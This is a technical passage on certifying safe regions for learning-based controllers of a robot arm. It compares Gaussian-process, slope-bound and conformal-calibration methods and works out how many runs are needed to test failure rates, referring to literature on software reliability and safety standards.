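| Data | Uncertainty at 0.30 | At 0.40 | At 0.50 | Certified region |
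|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run at 0.30 | 0.10 cm | 0.48 cm | 0.80 cm | 0.226 to 0.374 |
| Ten runs at 0.30 | 0.03 cm | 0.47 cm | 0.80 cm | 0.223 to 0.377 |
| One run at each of ten gains | 0.04 cm | 0.09 cm | 0.33 cm | 0.10 to 0.50 |

The nine extra runs at gain 0.30 move the edge of the region by only 0.003. Spreading the runs over different gains more than doubles the region. It is also almost as accurate at 0.30, because the kernel uses each run to inform the estimates at neighbouring gains. Spreading helps LoSBO too. With the same slope and error limits as before, it certifies gains from 0.185 to 0.415 with ten spread readings, but only 0.275 to 0.325 with ten repeats, the same as with a single run.

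However, the spread design works this well only if the engineer already knows the noise level. When neighbouring readings differ, the cause could be noise or a real change in the margin, and only the kernel separates the two. Repeats at the same gain measure the noise without relying on the kernel. *Replication or exploration?* (Binois, Huang and colleagues, 2017) describes them as "a pure look at noise, not obfuscated by signal". Ten repeats at gain 0.30 and ten at gain 0.9 would show that the noise grows with the gain, without any model of how it grows.

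A few repeats give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, though. If three runs have a sample standard deviation of 1 cm and the errors are Gaussian, the 95% confidence interval for the true value is 0.5 to 6.3 cm. With ten runs, it is 0.7 to 1.8 cm. Even ten runs are too few to learn much about the tails of the error distribution.

Whether to repeat a measurement also depends on the noise at gains the engineer has not tried. Binois and colleagues give an example with five tested inputs and two possible noise curves that agree at all five. The best sixth run for predicting the function over the whole range is a repeat under one curve and a new input under the other. Repeating is better when the noise elsewhere is high enough. They aim to predict simulations accurately, so their result doesn't directly give a rule for safe exploration, which also has to expand the safe region.

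*Batch Bayesian Optimization for Replicable Experimental Design* (2023) repeats noisier inputs more often, so that the averages at all inputs are equally accurate. The arm would need 100 runs at gain 0.9, where errors have a standard deviation of 1 cm, to match the accuracy of one run at gain 0.30, where the standard deviation is 1 mm.

Repeating a measurement can still be better if changing the input is slow. Binois and Larson assign a fixed penalty to each new setting and a smaller penalty to each run. If changing the gain takes ten minutes and a run takes one, ten runs at one new gain take 20 minutes, while one run at each of ten new gains takes 110.

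### Errors that repetition leaves in place

If the clearance sensor always reads 3 mm too high, the average of a thousand runs is also 3 mm too high. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2003) make the general point in *An uncertainty evaluation for multiple measurements by GUM* that repetition reduces uncertainty from random effects but not from systematic ones.

An example from ISO, the international standards body, shows how soon this limits accuracy. A laboratory compares the lengths of two metal gauges five times. A single comparison has a standard deviation of 13 nanometres, so the average of five has a standard deviation of 5.8. According to its certificate, the comparing instrument contributes another 3.9 nanometres of uncertainty from random errors and 6.7 from systematic ones, and further comparisons reduce neither. The total uncertainty, which is the square root of the sum of the squares,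 is 15.1 nanometres for one comparison, 9.7 for five and 7.8 for infinitely many. Five comparisons therefore achieve about three quarters of the possible improvement.

Fixed bounds handle a constant bias best, because the maximum error $E$ can include it. The sub-Gaussian band does not account for the bias, since its proof assumes that errors average zero. Calibration can't detect the bias either if the same sensor measures both the calibration runs and the new ones. The calibrated limit then holds for the next reading, but the true margin is still 3 mm lower. To find the bias, the engineer has to compare the sensor with a different instrument.

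Dividing the standard deviation by $\sqrt{n}$ is also sometimes wrong, as Eurachem's *Using repeated measurements to improve the standard uncertainty* warns chemists. The same applies to the arm if friction makes its actual clearance vary between runs, because safety then depends more on the spread of the runs than on the accuracy of their average. Suppose the margin averages 2 mm with a standard deviation of 1 mm. After 100 runs, the engineer knows the average to within about 0.1 mm, but about 2.3% of future runs will still break the limit.

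### Several limits at once

Tracking one quantity is enough if the system always exceeds the same limit first. If, at every gain being considered, the arm hits the obstacle long before its motor overheats, the engineer can ignore the temperature. Otherwise the region has to satisfy every limit, as it did for the pendulum that Tokmak and colleagues tuned.

The engineer could also merge all the limits into one by dividing each margin by a typical size and recording only the smallest result. This suits methods based on a maximum slope, because the minimum of several functions is never steeper than the steepest of them. It suits a Gaussian process less well, because the minimum of two smooth curves has a kink where they cross, and a curve with a kink has no finite RKHS norm under the squared-exponential kernel.

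If the limits stay separate, they have to share the allowed chance of failure. The simplest method is to split it, as for a series of experiments, so that ten limits with a total allowance of 1% get 0.1% each. For Gaussian errors, this raises the margin per limit from the 2.33 standard deviations needed for a single limit to 3.09. Bounding the errors jointly hardly helps if they are independent, since the exact joint margin is also about 3.09. The joint margin falls to 2.74 if every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.9, and to 2.33 if all ten errors always move together.

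Splitting the risk is therefore somewhat wasteful when the errors are strongly correlated, as clearance and overshoot probably are for the arm. The waste is modest under a Gaussian model but much larger without one. If the engineer knows only the mean and variance of each error, splitting a 1% risk ten ways raises the margin from about 10 to 31.6 standard deviations. With calibration, it raises the minimum number of runs from 99 to 999.

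Calibration can easily avoid this by giving each run a single score, its largest error across all the quantities, and calibrating that score. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) does this for a robot that moves among other agents, using the largest prediction error over all agents and time steps. Ninety-nine runs are then enough for a 1% violation probability, however many limits there are. The engineer has to record all the quantities in the same runs and divide each error by its typical size before taking the largest. Without this scaling, the quantity with the numerically largest errors determines the score, and the allowances for the others become needlessly wide.

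### From one step to a whole run

A model that predicts the next state to within 1 mm is less accurate by the tenth, because each later prediction starts from an uncertain state. In *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019) extend their 2018 method for carrying this uncertainty forward from one prediction to the next. They split the dynamics into a known model and an unknown error, and learn the error with a Gaussian process.

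After one step, the true state lies in an ellipsoid around the predicted state. For the next step, the method approximates the known model by a linear one at the ellipsoid's centre, and this linear model maps the ellipsoid to another ellipsoid. The method then adds a second ellipsoid to cover the Gaussian process band at the centre, the curvature of the known model, and how much the unknown error can change between the centre and the edge. The sum of two ellipsoids is not generally an ellipsoid, so the method encloses the sum in a slightly larger ellipsoid and repeats the process.

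In one dimension and without the curvature term, the half-width $r_t$ of the region follows

$$r_{t+1} = c\,r_t + b,$$

where $b$ is the one-step band and $c$ is the factor by which a step stretches the existing uncertainty. With $b$ = 1 mm and $c$ = 1.1, the half-width after ten steps is 16 mm. If feedback reduces $c$ to 0.8, it is 4.5 mm and never exceeds 5 mm. Koller and colleagues accordingly plan with a feedback rule that corrects deviations, since fixed commands can make the ellipsoids unreasonably large within a few steps. Drawing whole dynamics functions, as in the lane-change simulation described earlier, reduces the growth in another way, by keeping the model's error consistent from one step to the next.

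Every plan must also end in a set of states already known to be safe, as in Wabersich and Zeilinger's filter. The machine is then safe at all times with probability at least $1-\delta$. A single $\delta$ covers every step because Koller and colleagues assume a machine without random disturbances, so the only unknown is a fixed function.

Random disturbances add new risk at each step. *Conformal Koopman for Embedded Nonlinear Control with Statistical Robustness* (2026) sums calibrated one-step errors much as the formula above does, but its bound after $K$ steps holds only if the error stays within its limit at every step. If the engineer calibrates each step separately, the chances of failure add up, as they did for the 20 experiments.

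Vogel, Carron and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction-Based MPC for Stochastic Linear Systems*, avoid this by calibrating whole trajectories. They assume known linear dynamics and a set of recorded disturbance sequences. In a linear system with fixed feedback, the deviation from the planned path depends only on the disturbances, so the engineer can compute in advance the deviations that each recorded sequence would have caused. Each sequence's score is its largest deviation over all time steps, with the deviation at each step measured in standard deviations for that step. A quantile of these scores gives an ellipsoid for each step, and the deviations stay inside all the ellipsoids at once with the chosen probability. The planner then keeps the planned path far enough from the limits to leave room for the ellipsoids.

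The disturbances within a sequence can depend on one another, as long as the sequences are independent. In a simulated pendulum, Vogel and colleagues used 250 sequences to estimate the spread at each step and 500 to calibrate, with a target of 90% over the whole run. Splitting the 10% risk over the 120 steps they covered would have required at least 1,199 calibration sequences. Their comparison method, which splits the risk and applies Chebyshev's inequality, requires ellipsoids extending 49 standard deviations in every direction.

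In a version with noisy measurements, 92.3% of 1,000 new error trajectories stayed inside the region, and 99% of the runs stayed within the actual limits. The second figure is higher because the pendulum's target was well inside those limits. The method requires a linear system. In a nonlinear one, the deviations change with the plan, so the engineer couldn't compute them beforehand.

### Repeated trajectories of an unknown machine

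An engineer without a model of the dynamics can run the same control many times and count how often it is safe. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) uses repeated runs to build a safe region over controls, each described by a short list of parameters. The method runs each control it tries $Q$ times from fresh random starting states. From these trajectories it estimates the distribution of the state, the probability of being safe, and the probability of ending where the machine can be reset. Kernel regression extends the estimates to other controls and times. The method then tries the most uncertain control whose lower limits for both probabilities are high enough.

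The paper assumes smooth dynamics, at least one control known to be safe, and one known to allow a reset, and it presents these assumptions as mild. But the lower limits also depend on upper bounds for the RKHS norms of the safety and reset functions. Brogat-Motte and colleagues suggest overestimating these bounds if they are unknown. This is safe but slows exploration, and in the SafeOpt tests it often stopped exploration altogether.

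Their definition of safety uses the lowest probability of being safe at any one moment. As with the 20 experiments, this can be high even when the probability of staying safe for the whole run is low. An engineer who wants whole runs to be safe should count the runs that never leave the limits.

The theorem also needs many runs per control. In the paper's example of a sufficiently smooth system, this number, $Q$, has to grow like $N^3$, where $N$ is the number of controls tried. For 100 controls, that is on the order of a million runs each, ignoring constants. Most of these runs are needed to estimate the state's whole distribution. If the engineer only counted how many runs were safe, Hoeffding's inequality suggests that about 500 per control would give the accuracy the proof requires for the safety probability, with δ = 0.01.

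In the experiment, a simulated vehicle moved in a square with strong random disturbances in one area, and had to finish near its starting point. The method tried 1,000 controls and estimated the probabilities from 200 simulated paths each, far fewer than the theorem requires. With a stricter safety threshold, it explored fewer controls. Its predictions of the safety probability over 1,000 test controls had a mean squared error of 0.70 when it allowed a 10% chance of being unsafe, and 0.002 with no safety constraint. Always guessing 0.5 would give an error of at most 0.25, so the model with the 10% limit was useless over the full range of controls. It probably underestimated safety, because this kind of regression predicts a safety probability near zero far from its data. The paper doesn't report the error inside the certified region, which an engineer would need.

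### Many readings from one trajectory

A machine that can't return to its starting point has to learn from a single long run. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) show how to do this in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*. Their controller chooses a plan that is safe under all the dynamics that fit the data so far and that, under at least one of them, leads to a state where the model is still uncertain. If the machine reaches that state, the controller gets a measurement there. If the machine ends up somewhere else, the discrepancy is also informative, because it shows that the model was wrong along the way.

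The controller records a reading at every step but updates the model only once per plan. The proof guarantees only one informative reading per plan, so in the worst case most readings add little. In simulated drone and car-racing tasks, each run with ten random seeds, the method's total tracking loss relative to a controller with perfect knowledge was about a tenth that of two simpler methods, one that never learned and one that explored before pursuing the task.

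Readings along a trajectory are not independent. Each state follows from the previous one, so an arm moving fast now will still be moving fast a hundredth of a second later. The controller also chooses its next command in response to earlier errors. The errors may persist too, as when a gust of wind lasts for 50 steps. If successive errors have a correlation of 0.95 that fades geometrically, the average of 1,000 readings is only as accurate as the average of 26 independent ones.

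For the guarantees, it matters whether only the states depend on the past or the errors do too.

| Guarantee | States depend on the past, errors are fresh | Errors carry over between steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-Gaussian band with a norm bound | Holds | Fails in general |
| Fixed bounds on slope and error | Holds | Holds |
| Calibration on single time steps | Holds only if the errors don't vary with the state | Fails in general |
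| Calibration on whole, independent trajectories | Holds | Holds |

The sub-Gaussian band remains valid when the states are dependent, because its proof requires only that each new error has mean zero and thin tails, given everything that happened before. Prajapat and colleagues rely on this version. A drifting sensor violates that condition on the errors, because the last error helps predict the next. The scenario bounds for recorded disturbances require independent draws. If all 4,382 disturbances in the barrier-certificate example came from one windy afternoon, they would not be independent, and the formula would not apply.

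Using whole trajectories restores the guarantee but uses up data. A run of 1,000 steps counts as one calibration case instead of 1,000.

### What would settle the number

Theory gives some idea of how the number grows. Prajapat and colleagues prove that, with a squared-exponential kernel, no algorithm can guarantee a performance within about $\epsilon$ of the best with fewer readings than the order of

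$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\epsilon^2}\left(\log\frac{B}{\epsilon}\right)^{n/2},$$

where $\sigma$ measures the noise, $B$ is the norm bound and $n$ is the number of state variables. Halving the tolerance therefore takes at least four times as many readings. But the formula leaves out a constant factor, so it can't tell an engineer whether to plan for 30 runs or 3,000. The counts of one to four trajectories that Ahmadi and colleagues derived for a linear system with four states are exact, but they assume perfect measurements.

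A pilot experiment would be more useful. ISO's *Measurement uncertainty for metrological applications* (2005) describes nested experiments, which repeat measurements within each of several groups so that an analysis of variance can separate the sources of error. For the arm, the engineer could make a few runs on each of several days. Suppose the readings vary by 1 mm between runs on the same day and by another 2 mm between days. A hundred runs on one day would leave an uncertainty of 2 mm, whereas ten runs spread over five days would leave 0.95 mm. The same records would show how quickly the errors within a run become unrelated and whether the safety limits tend to fail together.

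The number of runs needed at one gain then depends mostly on how close its margin is to zero. If independent Gaussian errors have a standard deviation of 1 cm and the true margin is 8 mm, about nine runs typically bring the 99% lower limit above zero. With a true margin of 2 mm, it takes about 136. The engineer doesn't know the margin beforehand, so it is sensible to make a few runs first and repeat only those gains where it is still unclear whether the margin is above zero, using a band that remains valid for any number of readings.

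## How much testing a claimed region needs

An engineer can test a claimed region directly by running the arm at gains drawn from it and counting violations. This test works the same way whichever method computed the region. The engineer can also test the assumptions behind the region, such as the norm bound or the noise model. Those tests matter because the region must already be safe during the direct test, and because some failure rates are too low to test directly.

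### Counting runs without a failure

Suppose the engineer freezes the region, draws $N$ gains from it in the proportions in which customers will use them, and runs the arm once at each. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of such runs is unsafe, the probability that all $N$ are safe is $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. To rule out a violation probability of $\varepsilon$ or more with confidence $1-\delta$, this must be at most $\delta$, so the engineer needs

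$$N \geq \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}$$

runs without a violation. The same calculation gave the number of simulated errors in the scenario approach, but here each draw is a real run. At 95% confidence, $N$ is roughly $3/\varepsilon$.

| Violation probability to rule out | Confidence | Safe runs needed | Time at one minute per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 29 | Half an hour |
| 1% | 95% | 299 | 5 hours |
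| 0.1% | 99.9% | 6,905 | 4.8 days |
| 0.0001% | 95% | About 3 million | 5.7 years |

The requirement in the last row is reasonable. If each of 1,000 arms makes one run a minute and one run in a million is unsafe, the fleet has a violation about every 17 hours.

A region that meets the requirement can easily fail this test. If its true violation probability is 0.5%, half the permitted 1%, it gets through 299 runs without a violation only 22% of the time. The engineer can plan a longer test that tolerates some failures, using the formula that Paccagnan and colleagues give for held-out test sets:

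$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{N}{j}\varepsilon^j(1-\varepsilon)^{N-j} = \delta.$$

The solution $\varepsilon$ is the upper bound on the violation probability after $k$ failures in $N$ runs. To show with 95% confidence that this probability is below 1%, the engineer needs 473 runs with at most one failure, or 628 with at most two. A region with a true violation probability of 0.5% passes the 628-run test 39% of the time. The engineer has to choose the number of runs beforehand, because extending a failed test until it passes would invalidate the confidence level.

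### What the published runs show

Tokmak and colleagues tuned a real pendulum with sampled functions and had no violations in 20 experiments. If these had been independent draws from one fixed region, they would rule out violation probabilities above about 14% at 95% confidence, which is not enough to confirm the 10% limit the method allows. Under the same assumption, the 200 safe iterations they reported for their noise-sampling method on a simulated robot arm would rule out probabilities above about 1.5%.

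But the experiments were not independent, because the algorithm chose each setting using earlier results and recomputed the region after every experiment. If the claim is that the whole tuning process is safe, each study provides only one trial. One success rules out only failure rates above 95%. Testing a claim that the whole process fails at most 10% of the time would take 29 complete runs without a violation, or 580 experiments like those in the pendulum study.

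The LoSBO tests on artificial functions come much closer to this standard. They included 10,000 complete runs on each of 100 functions, with no violations, so the failure rate on any one of those functions is below 0.03% at 95% confidence. The evidence about other functions is much weaker because only 100 were tested. LoSBO could still fail often on up to 3% of the functions that the same generator produces.

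### Calibration and failure counts

Coppola and Mazo (2025), in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, argue that conformal prediction doesn't provide a way to certify a failure rate, though it seems to, and that three recent papers on the safety of control and autonomous systems misinterpreted it. Their argument concerns the version whose guarantee holds with a stated confidence over the calibration set.

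Suppose the engineer scores each of 299 calibration runs as 1 if it was unsafe and 0 if it was safe. Conformal prediction then returns a set of possible outcomes for the next run, containing either only "safe" or both "safe" and "unsafe". With suitable settings, it returns only "safe" only if none of the 299 runs failed. The theorem guarantees, with 95% confidence over the calibration runs, that the set has at least a 99% chance of containing the next outcome.

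If the true failure rate is 2%, the answer "safe" is right only 98% of the time, which is not good enough. The theorem still holds, because 99.8% of calibration sets contain at least one failure and give the answer "safe or unsafe", which is always right. The 95% therefore describes how often the method returns an adequate set of outcomes, and a set containing every outcome is always adequate. Coppola and Mazo conclude that the theorem does not estimate the failure rate and recommend standard binomial intervals such as Clopper–Pearson, whose one-sided version is the formula above.

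Their warning is useful, but they go too far in denying that the theorem can give a valid confidence interval. Suppose the engineer fixes the settings beforehand, claims a failure rate of at most 1% when the answer is "safe", and claims nothing when it is "safe or unsafe". Whatever the true rate is, this claim is false for at most 5% of calibration sets. This gives a valid but crude interval, which matches the count of 299 failure-free tests. Their counterexample is a case where the interval misses the true rate, as every confidence interval sometimes does.

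It is a mistake to claim 1% regardless of the result, or to choose the levels after seeing the calibration results, as Coppola and Mazo found one of the three papers had done. A binomial interval is better because it gives a bound for any number of failures.

### Designing first and validating afterwards

A separate test doesn't use what the design data showed about the risk. In *Data-Driven Safe Controller Synthesis for Deterministic Systems*, Chen, Shang and colleagues (2023) combine design and test data for a machine with unknown dynamics and no random disturbances. They compute a controller and a barrier function from $N$ random pairs of state and command, each with the observed next state. They then draw $N_0$ fresh pairs and count how many violate the barrier condition. Their formula bounds the violation probability using both sample sizes, the number of support constraints in the design,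 and the number of violations among the fresh pairs.

Suppose 1,000 design samples leave ten support constraints, and 100 validation samples show no violations. At 95% confidence, the upper bound on the violation probability is 2.2% from the design data alone, 3.0% from the validation data alone, and 1.8% from both together. With 1,000 validation samples and no violations, the combined formula gives 0.5% while validation alone gives 0.3%, so combining the data helps in this example only when validation samples are scarce.

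Chen and colleagues then use a maximum slope to get from "nearly all inputs" to "every input". For the arm, suppose the claimed region runs from gain 0.2 to 0.4, the margin changes by at most 20 cm per unit of gain, and readings are exact. The engineer tests 299 random gains in the region, and each has a margin of at least 0.4 mm. With 95% confidence, less than 1% of the region, a total length of 0.002, has a smaller margin. But if any gain in the region were unsafe, all the gains within 0.002 of it would have margins below 0.4 mm, and these would make up at least 1% of the region. So, with the same 95% confidence, no gain in the region is unsafe.

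With the slope limit, a 0.4 mm margin extends the conclusion from 99% of gains to all of them. The required margin rises steeply with the number of parameters. If the engineer tunes four parameters, each over a range of 0.2, the same 299 tests require a margin of 1.7 cm. Keeping the margin at 0.4 mm would take about a billion tests. If the true slope is 200, even the conclusion for the single gain fails unless every margin was at least 4 mm.

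### Which data could refute the assumptions?

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, describe how to account conservatively for a doubtful assumption by supposing that the system fails whenever the assumption is false. If the engineer sees a 5% chance that the norm bound is wrong, a guaranteed violation probability of 1% then rises to about 6%. Reducing the 1% to 0.1% only lowers the total to 5.1%, so further effort is better spent on checking the norm bound.

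| Assumption | Data that would refute it | What such data can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Norm at most $B$ | Readings that no curve with a norm of $B$ or less can fit | Sharp changes between tested gains |
| Slope at most $L$ | Two readings that differ by more than $L$ times their distance plus twice the maximum error | A steep stretch at untested gains |
| Noise model | Repeat runs whose spread or extremes don't fit the model | Rare large errors, and noise at other gains |
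| Sampling program for curves | Readings that lie outside nearly all the simulated curves | How often unusual curves occur |
| Exchangeability | Errors that grow over time or differ between conditions | A shift that hasn't happened yet |

None of these checks can prove an assumption true. Fiedler and colleagues consider it mostly harmless to assume that the unknown function has a finite norm. Data can show that an assumed bound on that norm is too low. In the earlier example, a drop to −0.8 cm between gains 0.30 and 0.37 would refute a bound of 1.3, but the engineer would discover the drop through a collision.

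A slope limit has the same problem, and measurement error makes the limit harder to refute. With $L = 20$ and errors of up to 3 mm, readings at two gains 0.01 apart must differ by more than 8 mm to contradict the limit. Tests at widely spaced gains can miss a steep stretch between them.

The noise model is easier to check, because the engineer can repeat a run at a safe gain as often as the budget allows. If 299 errors at gain 0.30, measured against a more accurate instrument, all stay below 3 mm, the engineer can be 95% confident that at least 99% of errors at that gain do. LoSBO, however, requires all errors to stay below its limit, and no finite number of repeats can show that.

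The engineer can learn about the tail of the distribution only from rare events. An error more than 3.09 standard deviations too high has a probability of 0.1% if the errors are Gaussian, and 0.31% if they follow a Student's t distribution with ten degrees of freedom and the same variance. In 100 repeats, the engineer would see no such error 90% of the time with Gaussian errors and 73% of the time with t-distributed errors. So 100 repeats without such an error hardly distinguish the two distributions, although the risk is about three times as high under the t distribution.

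A single arm provides only one draw for testing a program that simulates whole curves. If a reading falls below every one of 1,000 simulated curves, the program is probably wrong. But it would take 299 arms to show that fewer than 1% collapse in a way the program never produces.

Exchangeability takes fewer tests to refute than the other assumptions. Suppose the engineer has 999 calibration errors and 20 new ones. If they are exchangeable, the chance that the two largest errors are both new is 0.04%, so seeing this would be strong evidence of a shift. This check can detect a shift only after it has occurred, which is too late if the controller caused it by moving to a more dangerous gain.

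Tails and unvisited inputs are the hardest to check because informative data about tails are rare and data at unvisited inputs are dangerous to collect. A cautious algorithm makes the second problem worse by avoiding gains where the margin might collapse, so the data it collects contain almost nothing that could contradict its assumptions about those gains.

### When relearning makes old tests obsolete

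The failure-free count applies only to the region and controller that the engineer tested. Suppose the arm completes 299 safe runs at gains between 0.23 and 0.37, and further learning then extends the region to 0.46. The new part makes up 39% of the enlarged region, and the old runs are evidence about it only under an assumption that connects the two parts. Another 299 safe runs in the new part would restore the 1% claim, though the combined confidence would be 90% instead of 95%. If the region grows 20 times, testing every new part this way takes 5,980 runs.

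Shrinking the region requires less new testing, but still some. If the engineer cuts the region in half, the old test's upper bound on the violation probability doubles to 2%, because all the unsafe gains might be in the half that remains.

If the arm hasn't changed, a given gain behaves the same after relearning. But for a region over states, a new model usually means a new controller, so the same starting state leads to a different trajectory and the old tests no longer apply. For self-driving cars, *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts test results as evidence for a reliability claim only if they come from the same software version, and warns that frequent updates may make the necessary testing infeasible. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fix may introduce a new fault, and that gaining confidence in the fix requires running the software for a long time without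 seeing a failure.

Adaptive calibration, which *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals* (2026) also describes, leaves no fixed region to test 299 times. The engineer has to test the whole updating procedure instead, counting each complete deployment as one run.

Some evidence gathered before a controller is changed may still be useful afterwards. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) cites work by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues that uses safe operation before an update to support a claim about the vehicle afterwards, assuming the update was an improvement. An engineer could sometimes justify that assumption for the arm, for instance if the new controller only adds clearance to every planned path. After ordinary relearning, the engineer still needs the tests to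 find out whether the controller has improved.

### Failure rates too low to test

In 1993, two papers argued that testing cannot establish the reliability demanded of the most critical software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so testing one copy until it fails would take 1.14 million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies in parallel would take 114 years. Reliably distinguishing this system from one that fails ten times as often requires testing until the third failure, which would take 342 years with 10,000 copies.

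Finding and fixing faults during testing doesn't help enough. Butler and Finelli took published failure data for six programs and extrapolated the improvement from each fix. For one program, they predicted that 23 faults would have to be fixed before it was reliable enough, and that finding the last one would take 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion from Bayesian statistics. An observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, and sees a system run for a time $t_0$ without failing, should give it a probability of

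$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

of running for a further time $t$ without failing. After 1,000 safe hours, there is therefore only a 50% chance of another 1,000. To conclude from such a test that the system will probably last a million hours, the observer would practically have to believe it already.

Both papers are about software, where one odd combination of inputs can trigger a fault that leaves no trace in neighbouring cases. Littlewood and Strigini note that this lack of continuity rules out arguments that engineers use elsewhere, such as testing a part under more stress than it will meet in service. The arm has an advantage here because its margin is a measured distance, so a run that clears the obstacle by 5 cm is better evidence than one that clears it by 1 mm. The slope argument uses this, but it depends on the slope limit, and a programming fault in the arm's controller, which is also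 software, may violate any such limit.

### Prior evidence, simulation and a fallback

Prior evidence can reduce the number of tests. Conservative Bayesian inference starts from a partial belief and assumes the least favourable form for the rest. Suppose the engineer is 90% sure before testing that the violation probability is at most 0.01%, and has no view about the other 10%. In the worst case, the remaining 10% of belief lies just above the 1% limit. Then 76 safe runs, rather than 299, are enough to make the engineer 95% sure that the violation probability is at most 1%.

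The 90% is hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded all $n$ times it has been used. Starting from ignorance, the probability that it succeeds next time is $(n+1)/(n+2)$, so eight successes out of eight give 90%. But success here means a violation probability of at most 0.01%, and establishing that by testing takes about 30,000 safe runs for each of the eight machines. Prior evidence therefore reduces a manufacturer's testing only if someone has already done those runs, perhaps customers over years of normal use.

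Staged deployment provides such evidence gradually. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity* describes policies for self-driving cars that limit exposure at first and extend it as safe operation accumulates. This limits the damage an undetected fault can do early on, but the first users are still part of the test.

Simulation makes the number of runs much less of an obstacle. If a simulated run takes one second, 100 processors can complete 3 million in about eight hours. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, which looks back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agree that faster computers have made very extensive testing feasible, but add that the doubt then moves to other questions, such as whether the test equipment and the program that judges each result can be trusted. For the arm, the main doubt is whether the simulator reproduces the collapse at high gains.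 If the simulator lacks a kind of failure that occurs once in a million runs on the real arm, the engineer would need about 3 million real runs for a 95% chance of discovering it.

The most promising reply is to demand less of the learned controller and add a fallback, a simple controller that takes over when the machine approaches the edge of the region. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, argue more generally that a system's reliability should not depend directly on parameters that nobody can determine accurately. An RKHS norm is such a parameter. If a fallback based on well-understood physics can always stop the arm in time, a wrong norm reduces performance but does not cause a collision.

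An engineer who tests the fallback on its own can easily overestimate its benefit. Suppose the learned controller needs the fallback in 1% of runs, and the fallback fails in 1% of its own tests. The combined failure rate is 0.01% only if the fallback does as well in real emergencies as in those tests, and situations that one controller can't handle tend to be hard for another. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

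To avoid assuming independence, the engineer has to test the fallback in situations where it really takes over. If it takes over once per 100 runs, collecting 299 takeovers requires about 30,000 runs, as many as testing the 0.01% claim directly. The engineer can save runs by deliberately starting the machine in realistic emergencies or by proving the fallback safe. Littlewood and Strigini caution that a proof applies to a formal description of the machine and its surroundings, which may differ from the real machine and surroundings. For a short stopping manoeuvre, checking this description should be much easier than checking the norm of an unknown function.

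### What standards ask for

Established software standards acknowledge this problem but do not solve it. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, recommends probabilistic testing, most strongly at its highest safety level. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard also recognizes that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. A draft of DO-178B, the guideline for airborne software, relied on good practice and documentation. It set no numerical limits on software errors because its drafters had too little confidence in the available methods of estimating them. Littlewood and Strigini object that this amounts to requiring a very low failure probability but certifying the software by some other, insufficient method.

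British nuclear guidance from the early 1990s did not let risk assessments assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good the evidence seemed. A plant that needed a lower risk had to get it from separate safety mechanisms. A similar cap would suit learned regions well, since it would stop a designer from claiming a one-in-a-million violation probability from a theorem whose assumptions nobody has tested to that level.

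None of these documents was written for a controller that relearns in service. An approval based on test results would have to specify which changes such a controller may make without being tested again.

### Counting every run

The direct test takes 299 safe runs for a 1% claim whichever method computed the region, so a weaker assumption can only save runs outside this test. In the earlier examples, the Gaussian process reached gain 0.45 in two runs and LoSBO reached it in six. Calibration at the 1% level takes at least 99 runs and may need to be repeated each time the controller changes.

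A fair comparison would test every method on the same machines and hold each to the same violation probability and confidence. It would count the runs for learning, calibration, checking assumptions, the final test and retesting after each update, along with every violation. The person running the comparison would know the true safe regions, from detailed simulators or from hardware that can survive a failure. Some of the machines should break each method's main assumption, with a sudden collapse, heavy-tailed noise or a gradual drift, and the people applying the methods should not know which machines these are.

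Weaker assumptions would reduce the testing burden if the methods that use them reached a tested region in fewer runs overall, with no more violations. Saving 100 runs on checking would not help if calibration took 100 more. Whether the total falls probably depends on how often the controller changes, because a machine that keeps the same controller for ten years may need calibration only once, while one that relearns every night may need it repeatedly.
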